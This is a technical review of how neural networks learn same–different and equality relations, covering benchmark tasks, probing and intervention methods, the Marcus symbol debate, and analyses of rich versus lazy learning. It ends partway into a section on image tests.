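# Same–Different and Equality Relations Inside Trained Neural Networks

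## The same–different task and the evidence that a relation is abstract

In a same–different task, a person, an animal or a neural network receives two objects and reports whether they are the same. Psychologists use the task to study abstract thought, and computer scientists use it to find out what a trained network has learned. Sameness is among the simplest relations, but it is fully abstract because the answer does not depend on what the objects are. A trained network that answers correctly may have learned this relation, or it may have learned only cues that give the right answer on familiar objects.

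In a same–different task, a network might see two randomly generated closed curves and have to judge whether one is a copy of the other. Each curve appears as often beside its own copy as beside an unrelated shape, so no property of either curve alone, such as a notch at the top, helps the network answer. By contrast, a network can learn to recognize a labrador in a photograph from its fur, ears and muzzle. In Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?*, Matthew Ricci, a machine-learning researcher at Brown University, describes sameness as the simplest question about an image that "has nothing to do with its features".

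The point is exact when random bit patterns replace the curves. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, describe a generator that first picks the label, then fills an m × m grid with random values of 1 and −1, and then either copies that grid or draws a different one. For m = 4 there are 65,536 possible grids, each equally likely under both labels, and by symmetry the same holds for the second grid. A classifier that sees only one of the grids can therefore do no better than chance. Memorising pairs would help little, since there are about 4.3 billion ordered pairs, before counting the grids' possible positions in the image.

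### The tasks

Researchers work with a small family of tasks built on this relation.

- Pairwise identity: (a, a) is "same" and (a, b) is "different". Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, use the strictest version, in which "same" means the identical vector twice. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, use coloured shapes that must match in both shape and colour, so a red square and a blue square are "different".
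- Identity up to a transformation: two curves count as the same if sliding one across the image makes it coincide with the other. Harder versions also allow rotation and a change of size.
- ABA sequences: "ga ni ga" and "li na li" follow the ABA rule, while "ga ni ni" follows ABB. The test uses syllables that did not occur in training. In the version of Geiger and colleagues, a network that receives a new item x has to continue with some other item and then with x again.
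- Hierarchical equality: the input is two pairs, and the answer is positive if both pairs show the same relation. So (a, a) with (b, b) is positive, (a, b) with (c, d) is positive, and (a, a) with (b, c) is negative.
- Relational match-to-sample (RMTS), yes/no form: an image shows two pairs of objects, and the answer is "same" if the pairs agree in their relation. Logically this is hierarchical equality with pictures.
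- RMTS, choice form: a source pair appears with two target pairs, and the solver picks the target with the same relation. If the source is two circles, the right choice is two stars over a star and a cross. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, use this form.

The natural way to solve the tasks with several pairs is to judge each pair and then compare the judgements. In RMTS, "same" is then an intermediate result that a later step has to use, whereas in pairwise identity it is just the output. This makes the tasks with several pairs useful for studying a network's internals, because researchers can look for each pair's judgement in the middle of the network.

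Some RMTS experiments use large arrays of objects instead of pairs. An array of identical objects has much less visual variety than an array of different ones, so a solver can match arrays by their variety without considering the relation. Webb and colleagues use pairs for this reason.

### Two sets of test images

Most of the work on images goes back to the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), which Fleuret, Li and colleagues introduced in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (2011). It has 23 problems, each with two categories of black-and-white images, 128 pixels square, that a program can generate without limit. Each image in Problem 1 shows two random closed curves, which are identical up to translation in one category and different in the other. Participants needed about three images on average to learn the rule, and only one of the 20 failed. Seven of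 the 20 failed Problem 21, which allows translation, scaling and rotation.

Fleuret and colleagues also trained a boosting classifier, which adds up the votes of 1,000 simple rules. Each rule checks whether one number computed from the image is above a threshold. When the numbers were counts of black pixels in rectangles, the error on problem 1 was 43 percent after 10,000 training examples. Adding edge statistics reduced it to 13 percent, and with Fourier and wavelet coefficients, which describe repeating structure in an image, it fell to 1.6 percent. Fleuret and colleagues attribute such drops to symmetries that the Fourier features expose, and two copies of one shape do produce a regular ripple in an image's frequency spectrum. None of the rules isolates one curve and compares it with the other, so a high score on problem 1 is possible without anything like an object-by-object comparison.

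SVRT has other weaknesses. *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non–Local Tasks* (2021) points out that two different SVRT shapes rarely look even roughly alike, so an approximate comparison is enough to tell them apart. Kim and colleagues add that the 23 problems differ in the number and size of their objects, which makes it hard to tell whether a problem is difficult because of its rule or because of its images.

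Their replacement, parameterized SVRT (PSVRT), uses the random bit patterns described above. The experimenter sets the image size and the number and size of the patterns. Every image also serves a second task, in which the network reports whether the patterns lie side by side or one above the other. Because both tasks use the same images, the images cannot explain why a network learns one task and not the other.

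PSVRT scores measure different things in different studies. Kim and colleagues generated a continuous stream of new images and recorded accuracy during training, with no separate test set, because they wanted to know how readily a network learns the rule under different image settings. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) instead fixes the number of training patterns and tests on patterns the network has not seen. PSVRT is also flawed because two different patterns usually contain different numbers of black pixels, as *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) points out. Two random 4 × 4 patterns have equal counts only about 14 percent of the time, so a network that compared only the counts would score about 93 percent on a balanced set.

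### Networks, probes and interventions

The simplest network in this literature is a feed-forward network with one hidden layer. Geiger and colleagues join the vectors for the two objects, a and b, end to end and compute

h = ReLU([a; b]W₁ + c₁), y = softmax(hW₂ + c₂).

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, c₁ and c₂ are constants, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and softmax turns the result into probabilities for the two labels. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the correct labels more probable. Information flows from input to output, without loops.

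A convolutional network is a feed-forward network for images that applies the same small filters at every position, so early layers pick up edges and contrasts and later layers combine them into larger patterns. The basic network of Kim and colleagues had first-layer filters 4 pixels wide, for images 60 pixels wide in the baseline setting. Each of these filters covers only a small part of the image, and the two objects may be far apart.

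A vision transformer, by contrast, can link two distant objects in one step, through a single attention head. It cuts the image into square patches, 14 to 32 pixels wide in the networks of Lepori and colleagues, and turns each patch into a vector. Every layer then adds to each patch's vector, and this running total is the residual stream. Part of the addition comes from attention heads. For each patch, a head computes how much weight to give every other patch, near or far, and copies in information according to those weights. Lepori and colleagues placed each object inside exactly one or four patches, so they knew which vectors belonged to which object.

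Large vision networks usually start from pretrained weights rather than random ones. In pretraining, a network learns a broad task, such as matching photographs to captions, from a very large collection of examples. Fine-tuning then trains it further on the task of interest with far fewer examples. Lepori and colleagues used 6,400 images for their pairwise task.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property, such as "this pair is the same", from a network's internal state. If the probe succeeds on new images, the information is present in a readable form, but the network may not use it.

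Changing an internal state and observing the answer tests whether the network uses that state to compute it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a circuit for hierarchical equality. Gate B₁ outputs 1 if the first two inputs match, gate B₂ outputs 1 if the last two match, and gate C outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ agree. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so C is 0. On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, B₂ is 1. An interchange intervention runs the circuit on the first input again but fixes B₂ at its value from the second, which changes C to 1. In a trained network, the counterpart of B₂ may be a couple of units or a direction spread over hundreds of them, and distributed alignment search is a method for finding it.

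### Three grades of evidence

The weakest useful evidence that a relation is abstract is accuracy on new objects of the same kind as the training objects. Webb and colleagues used 100 written characters and held some out for testing. In their most extreme condition, they trained networks on two characters and tested them on the other 98. Geiger and colleagues allow no overlap between training and test objects, because with any overlap a network can succeed by using memorised fragments. A good score on such tests rules out memory of particular objects, but it doesn't rule out reliance on something the training and test objects share, such as a drawing style or a generator whose objects can be told apart by coarse comparison.

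*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) showed that standard feed-forward networks can do well on the SVRT versions of the task, although many readers had taken the results of Kim and colleagues to mean that such networks cannot learn same–different relations. According to Quanta Magazine, increasing the number of layers from six to 50 raised accuracy above 90 percent, but the study did not test the deeper network on images from outside SVRT.

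High accuracy is harder to achieve on objects that look different from those in training. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers, cognitive scientists at the University of Bristol, tested convolutional networks on such objects. Quanta Magazine reports that thickening the outlines from one pixel to two often cut a network's accuracy from near perfect to barely above chance. If a network stays accurate after a change like this, it does not depend on the cue that changed. How much more the result shows is a matter of judgement, because there is no agreed scale for how different a new kind of object is. With a pretrained network, it may also be unclear which objects are new, because outsiders seldom know all of its training data.

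Failure on unfamiliar objects is also ambiguous, because a network with a good comparison step could still fail if it represents the new objects badly. Lepori and colleagues found that trouble with either representing objects or comparing them can keep a network from learning the relation. They also stress that very different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, which limits what we can learn from a network's answers alone.

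The most direct evidence comes from changing an internal state and finding that the answer changes as predicted. Lepori and colleagues tested this in a pretrained vision transformer that they had fine-tuned on yes/no RMTS. Their probe could accurately classify a pair as "same" or "different" from about layer 5 through the last layer. At layer 5, adding the probe's "different" direction to the vectors of a matching pair reliably made the network treat the pair as a mismatch. In deeper layers the intervention mostly failed even though the probe still worked, so the probe alone would have been misleading about where this information affects the answer. As a control, they added the direction that a pair already had, which did not reliably flip any answers.

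Even a clean intervention covers only the objects in the experiment. A state may stand for "same" across 16 shapes and 16 colours but not for a seventeenth shape. A more philosophical difficulty is that what an intervention shows depends on which descriptions of the network's state one accepts, and researchers disagree about how liberal to be. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit that gives the same answers as the first but computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. It also has a gate that checks the first pair, but altering that gate does not change the answer, so the two circuits look plainly different. Yet if one redefines the variables so that the idle gate and the final answer together encode "the second pair matches", the second circuit translates exactly into the first.

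### The dispute over symbols

The debate over what networks can represent predates these experiments. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that classical theories of mind posit symbols that combine by rules, and that neural-network theories do not. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) summarizes their challenge as explaining why thought is systematic without merely building a classical symbol system out of network parts. Gary Marcus made equality the test case. In 1999 he and his colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants extend ABA patterns to new syllables, and argued that a broad class of recurrent networks (networks with loops) could not learn the general rule. In 2001 he extended the claim to feed-forward networks and plain identity, in an argument that depends on input units that training never activates. Other researchers responded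 with networks that learned at least part of the task, but the two sides could not agree on what kind of generalization would count. Geiger and colleagues accept Marcus's result for networks that give each object or property its own input unit, but reject it for neural networks in general.

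## How a small network can judge equality for objects it has never seen

### Input units that stay silent in training

The part of Marcus's argument that Geiger and colleagues accept follows from the way training changes a weight. After each example, the learning algorithm corrects the weight between input unit j and hidden unit k by an amount proportional to

xⱼ × δₖ,

where xⱼ is the activity of the input unit and δₖ is the error signal that reaches the hidden unit. If xⱼ is zero in every training example, every correction is zero too, and the weight keeps the random value it started with. Nothing the network learns about its other inputs helps, because each input unit has its own weights. Many training procedures also penalize large weights, which would pull the unused weight toward zero, but a weight of zero only makes the network ignore the unit.

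Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, based his argument on the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Suppose a learner sees 2 paired with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8, and then has to find the partner of 7. People answer 7. But a rule that copies even numbers and subtracts one from odd numbers fits the examples just as well, and it gives 6.

In binary code, one would expect a network to learn the second rule. Even numbers end in 0, so with one unit per digit, the last input unit and the correct value of the last output unit are both 0 throughout training. A network that copies the other digits and always ends in 0 gets every training example right, but it turns 7 (00111) into 6 (00110). *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) repeated the test on the numbers 0 to 31 with five input and five output units, training on even numbers and testing on odd ones. A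 single-layer network failed the test.

The evidence about people is informal. In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus (2003) pairs each of 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 with itself and asks what goes with 1111. He reports that the people he has asked say 1111, and he doubts that anyone would say 1110.

Marcus's claim is about learning. A network can copy all five digits if each input unit is connected to the output unit for the same digit, but training on even numbers does not lead to those weights. Marcus also grants that the outcome depends on how the input is coded. If a single unit represents the whole number by its level of activity, one connection with a weight of 1 copies every number, whether or not it occurred in training. He regards such a network as implementing an algebraic rule, though, so he does not consider it an alternative to rules.

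Sharing weights between digits also solves the problem. *Extrapolation in NLP* notes that a convolutional network generalizes to inputs of any length because what it learns from one digit applies to the others. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) adds that the task is easy for people because the identity function is obvious to them. In the network, the input and output units are separate, and nothing marks the fifth input unit as corresponding to the fifth output unit. The network would have to learn which units correspond, and it cannot learn this for a unit that is never active.

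### The infant study and the simulations of 1999

The 1999 infant study tested a similar kind of copying. By Marcus's account, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to three-word sentences. Some heard only ABA sentences and others only ABB. The researchers then played sentences made entirely of new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and measured how long the infants looked at flashing lights associated with the speakers. The infants looked longer when a sentence broke the pattern they had heard.

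An infant could tell ABA from ABB by noticing whether a word occurs twice in a row. Marcus and his colleagues therefore compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, and infants told those apart too. The infants might still have attended only to the last two words, but Marcus cites pilot data in which infants distinguished AAB from BAB, which both end in AB.

To predict the last word of "wo fe wo", a learner has to copy a word that did not occur in training. Some well-known networks of the time, such as Jeffrey Elman's sentence-prediction model, gave every word its own input unit. The units for "wo" and "fe" would have been inactive throughout the two minutes of training, so such a network would have no basis for a prediction.

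Geiger and colleagues list the 1999 replies by Zoltán Dienes and his co-workers, Mark Seidenberg and Elman, and Michiro Negishi. One dispute was over labelled counterexamples, which Marcus thought it unreasonable to show a network because the infants had heard only sentences that fit the pattern. Some connectionists also doubted that looking times could show that infants use rules, because a statistical learner with a good way of encoding speech might behave the same way. The mechanism therefore remains an open question. Geiger and colleagues point out that the debate covered only a narrow range of network designs and input codes.

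### Basic equality with random vectors

In experiments that first appeared in 2020 and were published in *Psychological Review* in 2023, Geiger and colleagues replaced the localist input code with random vectors. A localist code gives each object a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. In a random vector, every position holds some non-zero number, and objects differ in their overall pattern. Both codes identify an object without describing its properties. With random vectors, however, all objects use the same input units and therefore the same weights, so training on some objects also sets the weights that process new ones.

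*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* points out that random vectors are equivalent to a localist code followed by a fixed random matrix. The matrix adds no information about the objects and only spreads each one over units that the others also use.

A code with one unit per property, such as "red" or "square", lets a network handle some new objects but not others reliably. A network that has seen red squares and blue triangles can handle a blue square, since both of its units were active in training. If no circle occurred in training, the weights of the "circle" unit are untrained and the response to a circle is unpredictable. Geiger and colleagues ruled out localist and binary feature codes by this argument, without training networks on them for comparison.

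The first experiment used the network with one hidden layer described earlier. Half of the training pairs were identical vectors and half were different ones, and none of the test vectors had appeared in training. The object vectors had between 2 and 100 numbers, and the hidden layers had between 2 and 100 units. With 100 hidden units, most networks passed 90 percent accuracy after 1,000 training examples and were close to perfect by 1,250. Networks with 10, 25 or 50 hidden units also came close to perfect but needed more examples. The reported curves are averages over 20 runs with the best training settings.

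The network learned equality faster when its input vectors were pretrained. Geiger and colleagues assigned each object 3, 5 or 10 arbitrary yes/no properties and trained a small network to predict them from the object's vector, adjusting the vectors as well. The adjusted vectors still look random, but a straight boundary separates the objects that have a property from those that do not. The gain was largest with ten properties. None of the properties were related to equality, so the benefit must come from the more orderly arrangement of the objects.

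### ABA sequences from positive examples

Producing ABA sequences with new items also creates a problem at the output. A language model normally has one output unit per word, and the unit for a new word would never be the correct output during training. Geiger and colleagues instead had their network output a vector, and they took the training or test item with the nearest vector as its answer.

The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory that it can keep or overwrite at each step. The training vocabulary had 20 items, which gives 20 × 19 = 380 ABA sequences. Training included all of them many times, with no counterexamples. In the test, the network had to complete the pattern for a new item and then produce the marker that ends a sequence.

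The networks learned to apply the pattern to new items, which answers the objection about labelled counterexamples. They memorized the 380 training sequences very quickly, but their accuracy on new items rose much more slowly. The best results came from two-dimensional object vectors and a 100-dimensional hidden state, and pretrained inputs brought no improvement. The experiment shows that a network can learn the pattern from positive examples, but it does not explain how infants learn it in two minutes.

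Geiger and colleagues also construct an LSTM by hand to show that a solution exists. It stores x, outputs half of x at the first step, and outputs x at the second. Although half of x is a different vector from x, the nearest item to it may well be x. In that case, the output would be scored as x, x and counted as wrong under the experiment's rule. The trained networks are therefore better evidence than the construction.

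### Hierarchical equality after training on basic equality

Hierarchical equality requires comparing relations, an ability that David Premack, a psychologist who studied apes, suggested might depend on language. Geiger and colleagues gave the task to their simplest network by joining all four object vectors into one input. With 10 numbers per object and 100 hidden units, the network needed more than 95,000 training examples to come close to perfect accuracy. With 50 numbers per object, a comparable network made no real progress on the same amount of data. Adding a second hidden layer reduced the number of examples needed to a little over 20,000, and pretrained inputs reduced it to somewhat more than 10,000. People in similar experiments typically see dozens or hundreds of examples.

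In a further experiment, the network learned only basic equality, and Geiger and colleagues then used it three times:

h₁ = ReLU([a; b]W₁ + c₁), h₂ = ReLU([c; d]W₁ + c₁), h₃ = ReLU([h₁; h₂]W₁ + c₁).

The first two steps process the two pairs of objects, and the third processes the two resulting hidden vectors as if they were objects, so hidden vectors must be the same length as object vectors. The output layer, also taken from the basic task, takes h₃ as input. Before training on any examples of the hierarchical task, networks of every size scored above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and those with 50 numbers per object averaged 67 percent. After a few thousand examples of the new task, most scored close to 100 percent.

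A score of 67 percent is well short of a solution. A plausible reason is that the pairs (a, a) and (b, b) both count as "same" but produce different hidden vectors, so a strict equality test on those vectors would wrongly return "different". Two mismatched pairs probably produce hidden vectors that are even less alike, and such pairs were the hardest inputs in the later version of the study.

The researchers wired the network to judge each pair first and then compare the judgements, so the experiment shows that a learned comparison can be reused at a higher level. Interventions on the hidden states of a network without this wiring could test whether it computes the two judgements at all.

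### What survives of Marcus's argument

Geiger and colleagues accept the point about silent units and reject only the conclusion that networks need built-in symbolic operations to solve hard relational tasks.

The results of Geiger and colleagues are also weaker evidence against Marcus's original claim than they may seem. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) restates the claim as a limit on generalization outside the "trained subspace", for networks that use many units per variable. In the binary task, the even numbers used for training lie in a four-dimensional part of a five-dimensional space, and the odd numbers lie outside it, displaced at right angles. By contrast, twenty random vectors of ten numbers each almost certainly span all ten dimensions, so any new random vector lies within the space they span. The test objects of Geiger and colleagues were therefore new but still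 inside the trained subspace.

The two sides could agree on all of these results and still disagree about whether the networks are symbolic. Marcus accepts that some networks implement algebraic rules, and he might say the same of a network that has learned equality. Geiger and colleagues consider their networks non-symbolic but think that part of the dispute is largely about terminology. Either way, a network's success on new objects depends on whether the units and directions that encode them varied in training.

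### A hand-built solution with four hidden units

A network with one hidden layer can compare two vectors by subtracting them. Geiger and colleagues use two hidden units for each coordinate i, with outputs ReLU(aᵢ − bᵢ) and ReLU(bᵢ − aᵢ). Only one of the two can be active at a time, so their sum is |aᵢ − bᵢ|. Adding these sums across all coordinates gives the total difference between the objects, and the network outputs "same" if the total is below a threshold. For objects described by ten numbers, this takes 20 hidden units. However small the threshold is, some pairs of nearly identical objects will fall below it. Geiger and colleagues prove that any network with continuous outputs has this limitation, unless a tie between the two labels counts as "same".

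William Tong and Cengiz Pehlevan found a solution with only four hidden units, whatever the length of the vectors, in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*. It reduces each object to a single number, its projection on one direction. In their example, this is simply the sum of the object's coordinates. Let p be the projection of the first object and q that of the second, and let s = p + q and t = p − q. The hidden units compute

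ReLU(s), ReLU(−s), ReLU(t), ReLU(−t).

The first two add up to |s| and the last two to |t|. The output adds the first two and subtracts the last two after multiplying them by a number ρ:

f = |s| − ρ|t|.

The answer is "same" if f is positive and "different" if it is negative. If the objects are identical, then p = q and t = 0, so f = 2|p|. This is positive for any ρ unless p is exactly zero, which almost never happens.

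| Projections p and q | ρ | Calculation of f | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 5 | 1.2 − 5 × 0 = 1.2 | same, correct |
| 0.6 and −0.2 | 5 | 0.4 − 5 × 0.8 = −3.6 | different, correct |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 5 | 1.1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.6 | same, wrong |

The last pair would need a ρ above 11, and a closer pair would need a larger one. How often such errors occur depends on how the objects are distributed. Tong and Pehlevan draw each of an object's d coordinates from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. For two different objects, p and q are then independent normal variables with variance 1. Both s and t have variance 2, and their covariance is Var(p) − Var(q) = 0. Because s and t are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent.

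Now plot each different pair as a point, with |s| on the horizontal axis and |t| on the vertical axis. Since s and t are independent normal variables with equal variance, the angle of the point above the horizontal axis is equally likely to be anything from 0 to π/2. The network answers "different" when |t| is greater than |s|/ρ, which happens when the angle is greater than arctan(1/ρ). The share of different pairs that it classifies correctly is therefore

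1 − (2/π) arctan(1/ρ) = (2/π) arctan ρ.

The network correctly classifies exactly half of different pairs at ρ = 1, about 87 percent at ρ = 5, and 94 percent at ρ = 10. It needs a ρ of about 64 to reach 99 percent. Since it always classifies identical pairs correctly, its accuracy on a balanced test is about 94 percent at ρ = 5 and 97 percent at ρ = 10.

A very large ρ works only if copies are exact. Suppose two slightly noisy versions of one object have projections of 0.60 and 0.58. At ρ = 5, f is 1.18 − 0.10 = 1.08, and the answer is "same". At ρ = 100, f is 1.18 − 2 = −0.82, and the answer is "different".

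Each hidden unit has one set of weights for the first object and another for the second. In the units that compute s and −s, the two sets are parallel (they point in the same direction), so identical objects make equal contributions that add up. In the units that compute t and −t, the two sets are antiparallel (they point in opposite directions), so the contributions of identical objects cancel out. Activity in an antiparallel unit therefore proves that the objects differ. Activity in a parallel unit is much weaker evidence of sameness, because different objects activate these units too. The variance of s is 4 for identical pairs and 2 for different pairs.

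The parallel units are necessary because the network has no constants. With antiparallel units alone, f would be zero for identical pairs and negative for the rest, never positive. Geiger and colleagues can omit the parallel units because their network has a threshold. The four-unit network instead compares |t| with |s|, so its answer stays the same if both objects become a hundred times larger or smaller. With a fixed threshold, the answer can depend on scale, and two different objects with very small coordinates would be judged the same because their difference would fall below the threshold.

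The main weakness of the four-unit solution is that it uses only one direction. The objects (0.9, −0.3) and (0.1, 0.5) are different, but the coordinates of each add up to 0.6. The network therefore computes f = 1.2 and outputs "same", and no value of ρ can correct this. A second direction, such as the first coordinate minus the second, gives projections of 1.2 and −0.4, which distinguish the objects.

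With more hidden units, a network can add up |s| and ρ|t| over several directions. Two different objects may have similar projections on one direction, but they are unlikely to on many. If the directions are at right angles and the objects are random as before, adding a second direction raises the share of different pairs classified correctly at ρ = 5 from 87 to about 96 percent. With 25 directions, a ρ of 2 is enough for more than 99 percent, and with such a small ρ the network also tolerates some noise in the copies. Tong and Pehlevan also found parallel and antiparallel weights in trained networks when training changed the hidden layer substantially.

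## How learning regime and number of training objects decide what a small network learns

A network large enough to represent the four-unit solution may still not learn it. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan attribute the outcome to how much training changes the hidden layer. If the layer changes substantially (rich learning), three to five training objects can be enough. If it stays close to its random starting point (lazy learning), the network can still learn the task but often needs hundreds or thousands of objects.

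### The network and its richness parameter

The network has one hidden layer and computes

f(x) = (1 / (γ√d)) × Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x).

Here x is the two objects joined end to end, d is the number of coordinates per object, wᵢ is the vector of weights into hidden unit i, and aᵢ is that unit's output weight. A positive f means "same". The hidden layers have between 1,024 and 4,096 units.

The parameter γ sets the richness. Dividing the network's output by a tiny γ magnifies the effect of every weight change, so the network can fit its training data while its hidden weights barely move. With γ = 1, the weights have to move much further to change the output by the same amount. Tong and Pehlevan also scale the learning rate by γ² so that the output changes at a comparable speed in both cases. They use γ = 1 for their richest networks and γ = 0.00001 for lazy ones.

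Before training, Tong and Pehlevan draw L random vectors, called symbols, and build every training pair from them. Half of the training pairs match. Each test pair consists of newly drawn symbols. With L = 3 there are only nine possible training pairs, three matching and six mismatched, and the network trains on them repeatedly. L therefore measures the variety of the training data, not its amount, unlike the example counts of Geiger and colleagues. Tong and Pehlevan's scores are somewhat inflated because they report the best test accuracy that a network reached at any point in training.

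### The maximum-margin theorem

The margin of a training pair is f if the pair matches and −f if it does not, so a large margin means a clearly correct answer. Earlier theoretical work suggests rich learning tends toward weights with the largest possible margin. Tong and Pehlevan prove what such weights look like in a simplified network whose hidden units square their input instead of applying ReLU. Half the output weights are fixed at +1 and half at −1, and each wᵢ has length 1. The theorem concerns the average margin over the training set, in the limit of infinitely many symbols and training pairs.

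A unit's weights consist of a half v for the first object and a half u for the second. On a matching pair (z, z), the unit's input is (v + u) · z, and its mean square is |v + u|²/d. On a mismatched pair, the mean square is (|v|² + |u|²)/d, so the difference between the two is 2v · u/d. This difference should be as large as possible for a unit with output weight +1, which requires the halves to be parallel (v = u), and as negative as possible for a unit with output weight −1, which requires them to be antiparallel (v = −u).

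This result concerns the best weights and doesn't establish that training reaches them. It also doesn't account for the size of the output weights. If they are all equal in size, as with ρ = 1 in the four-unit solution, accuracy is only about 75 percent.

### The accuracy estimate

For ReLU networks with few training symbols, Tong and Pehlevan replace the proof with a heuristic model of training. When d is large, the training symbols are nearly at right angles, so two numbers per symbol, one for each position in the pair, describe a unit's weights. Every training pair that activates the unit changes the corresponding numbers by one.

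In a unit with a positive output weight, the pair (A, A) raises both of A's numbers, while (A, B) lowers A's first number and B's second. Over time A's two numbers become both positive or both negative, which makes the weights parallel. In a unit with a negative output weight, these changes have the opposite signs. If A's two numbers have a positive sum, (A, A) activates the unit and pushes the sum down, and mismatched pairs push it back up. The sum stays near zero while the two numbers grow apart, for instance to 6 and −6, and the weights become antiparallel.

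The model ignores the exact size of each update, treats the hidden units as independent, and uses an average for how symbols affect each other. That average should be 0.5, and in 100 simulations of the simplified process with 16 symbols, it was 0.51 for positive output weights and 0.50 for negative ones.

The accuracy estimate also needs ρ, the ratio of the negative output weights to the positive ones. A rough argument gives 2, but ten trained networks had an average of 1.56, and Tong and Pehlevan use 1.5. They assume that the network classifies every matching pair correctly. For a mismatched pair, they treat the contributions of the parallel and antiparallel units as two independent sums of L(L − 1) random terms each. The number of terms is an informed guess. The result is

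accuracy ≈ 1/2 + 1/2 Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2)))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The 13 is the value of (ρ² + 1)/(ρ − 1)² at ρ = 1.5.

| Training symbols L | Value of the square root | Φ | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.816 | 91% |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.898 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.950 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 3.48 | 0.9998 | 99.99% |

With only two training symbols, ρ stays near 1 and the estimate falls to 75 percent, although the trained weights are still parallel and antiparallel.

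The dimension d does not appear in the formula. In simulations, the accuracy of rich networks closely followed the estimate and did not change with d. Because the formula contains a ratio measured in trained networks, this agreement mainly supports its general form, in which accuracy rises steeply with L and does not depend on d.

### What a lazy network can still use

A lazy network cannot make its hidden weights parallel or antiparallel, but matching and mismatched pairs also differ statistically. In Tong and Pehlevan's example, the variance of the sum of all 2d input coordinates is twice as large for matching pairs, as in the four-unit solution.

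Random hidden units show a weaker form of this difference. If the two halves of a unit's weights are equally long and the angle between them has cosine c, the variance of the unit's input is 1 + c times as large for matching pairs as for mismatched ones. In random weights, c is typically about 1/√d in size, so at d = 100 the variances differ by roughly 10 percent. The network can use this difference by giving positive output weights to units with positive c and negative output weights to units with negative c. The simulated lazy networks showed some correlation between c and the output weights, though the two halves of their hidden weights were far from parallel or antiparallel.

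Tong and Pehlevan also prove an upper bound on the test error of an infinitely wide lazy network. In such a network, each training pair in effect pushes the output for a new pair toward its own label, by an amount that depends on the angle between the two pairs. For a new matching pair (z, z), the dot product with a matching training pair (s, s) is 2z · s, which has a mean square of 4/d. The dot product with a mismatched training pair (s, t) is z · s + z · t, which has a mean square of 2/d. If the new pair is mismatched, both mean squares are 2/d. So matching training pairs have a larger mean square than mismatched ones only when the new pair also matches, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

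Over P independent votes, the advantage adds up to something proportional to P/d, while random variation grows only as √P. The chance of an error depends on the square of their ratio, which is P/d². Keeping the votes independent requires a number of symbols proportional to P, and the error is therefore at most of the order of

exp(−L/d²).

If 500 symbols keep this bound at a given level, 2,000 keep it there after the dimension doubles. The bound only guarantees that this many are sufficient, so fewer might be enough, but in the simulations the number needed did grow roughly with d².

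The published proof needs a small repair. To ensure that mismatched pairs are classified as "different", it gives mismatched training pairs slightly stronger votes, for example 1.1 instead of 1. In high dimensions, this fixed excess would outweigh an advantage that shrinks as 1/d. If the excess also shrinks as 1/d, the same steps give the same exponent.

Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, look more closely at which symbols the training examples share. They study networks in which only the output layer is trained, and same–different is one of their tasks. Their baseline is an ideal classifier that uses only whether an example has the form αα or αβ. A trained network departs from this ideal because some of its training examples happen to share symbols. With ten symbols, two matching pairs share a symbol 10 percent of the time, a matching and a mismatched pair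 20 percent, and two mismatched pairs about 38 percent.

More symbols make such overlaps rarer on average, but Guan and Bradic show that this average can be misleading, because two training sets can use every symbol equally often and contain equally many overlaps, yet one can have its overlaps concentrated on a few examples. They prove that a network classifies new symbols correctly, with high probability, if the ideal classifier's margin is larger than a bound on the combined effect of the overlaps. This requires the fixed features to separate the two forms. The features in Tong and Pehlevan's lazy network do separate them, but by an amount that shrinks as d grows.

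### Noisy copies

Tong and Pehlevan also relax the strict standard of exact identity by adding independent random noise to both objects in each pair. The correct answer is "same" if both objects came from the same symbol. They compare the trained networks with two ideal observers, each of which chooses the more probable answer given its assumptions about where symbols come from.

The generalizing observer assumes that symbols come from the full normal distribution. It outputs "same" when the dot product of the two vectors exceeds a threshold that rises with their lengths. The memorizing observer assumes that every symbol is one of the L training symbols. It checks whether a single training symbol explains both vectors better than two different ones do, which is the wrong comparison when the test symbols are new.

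In simulations with d = 64, rich networks trained on enough symbols matched the accuracy of the generalizing observer at every noise level tested. Lazier networks levelled off at lower accuracies. At higher noise levels they still tended to do better than the memorizing observer, so they had learned something that applied to new symbols.

### Tests on images

The theory covers random vectors, and Tong and Pehlevan tested whether its predictions also hold for images. They used the same network, with one hidden layer, and fed it each image as a single list of pixels.

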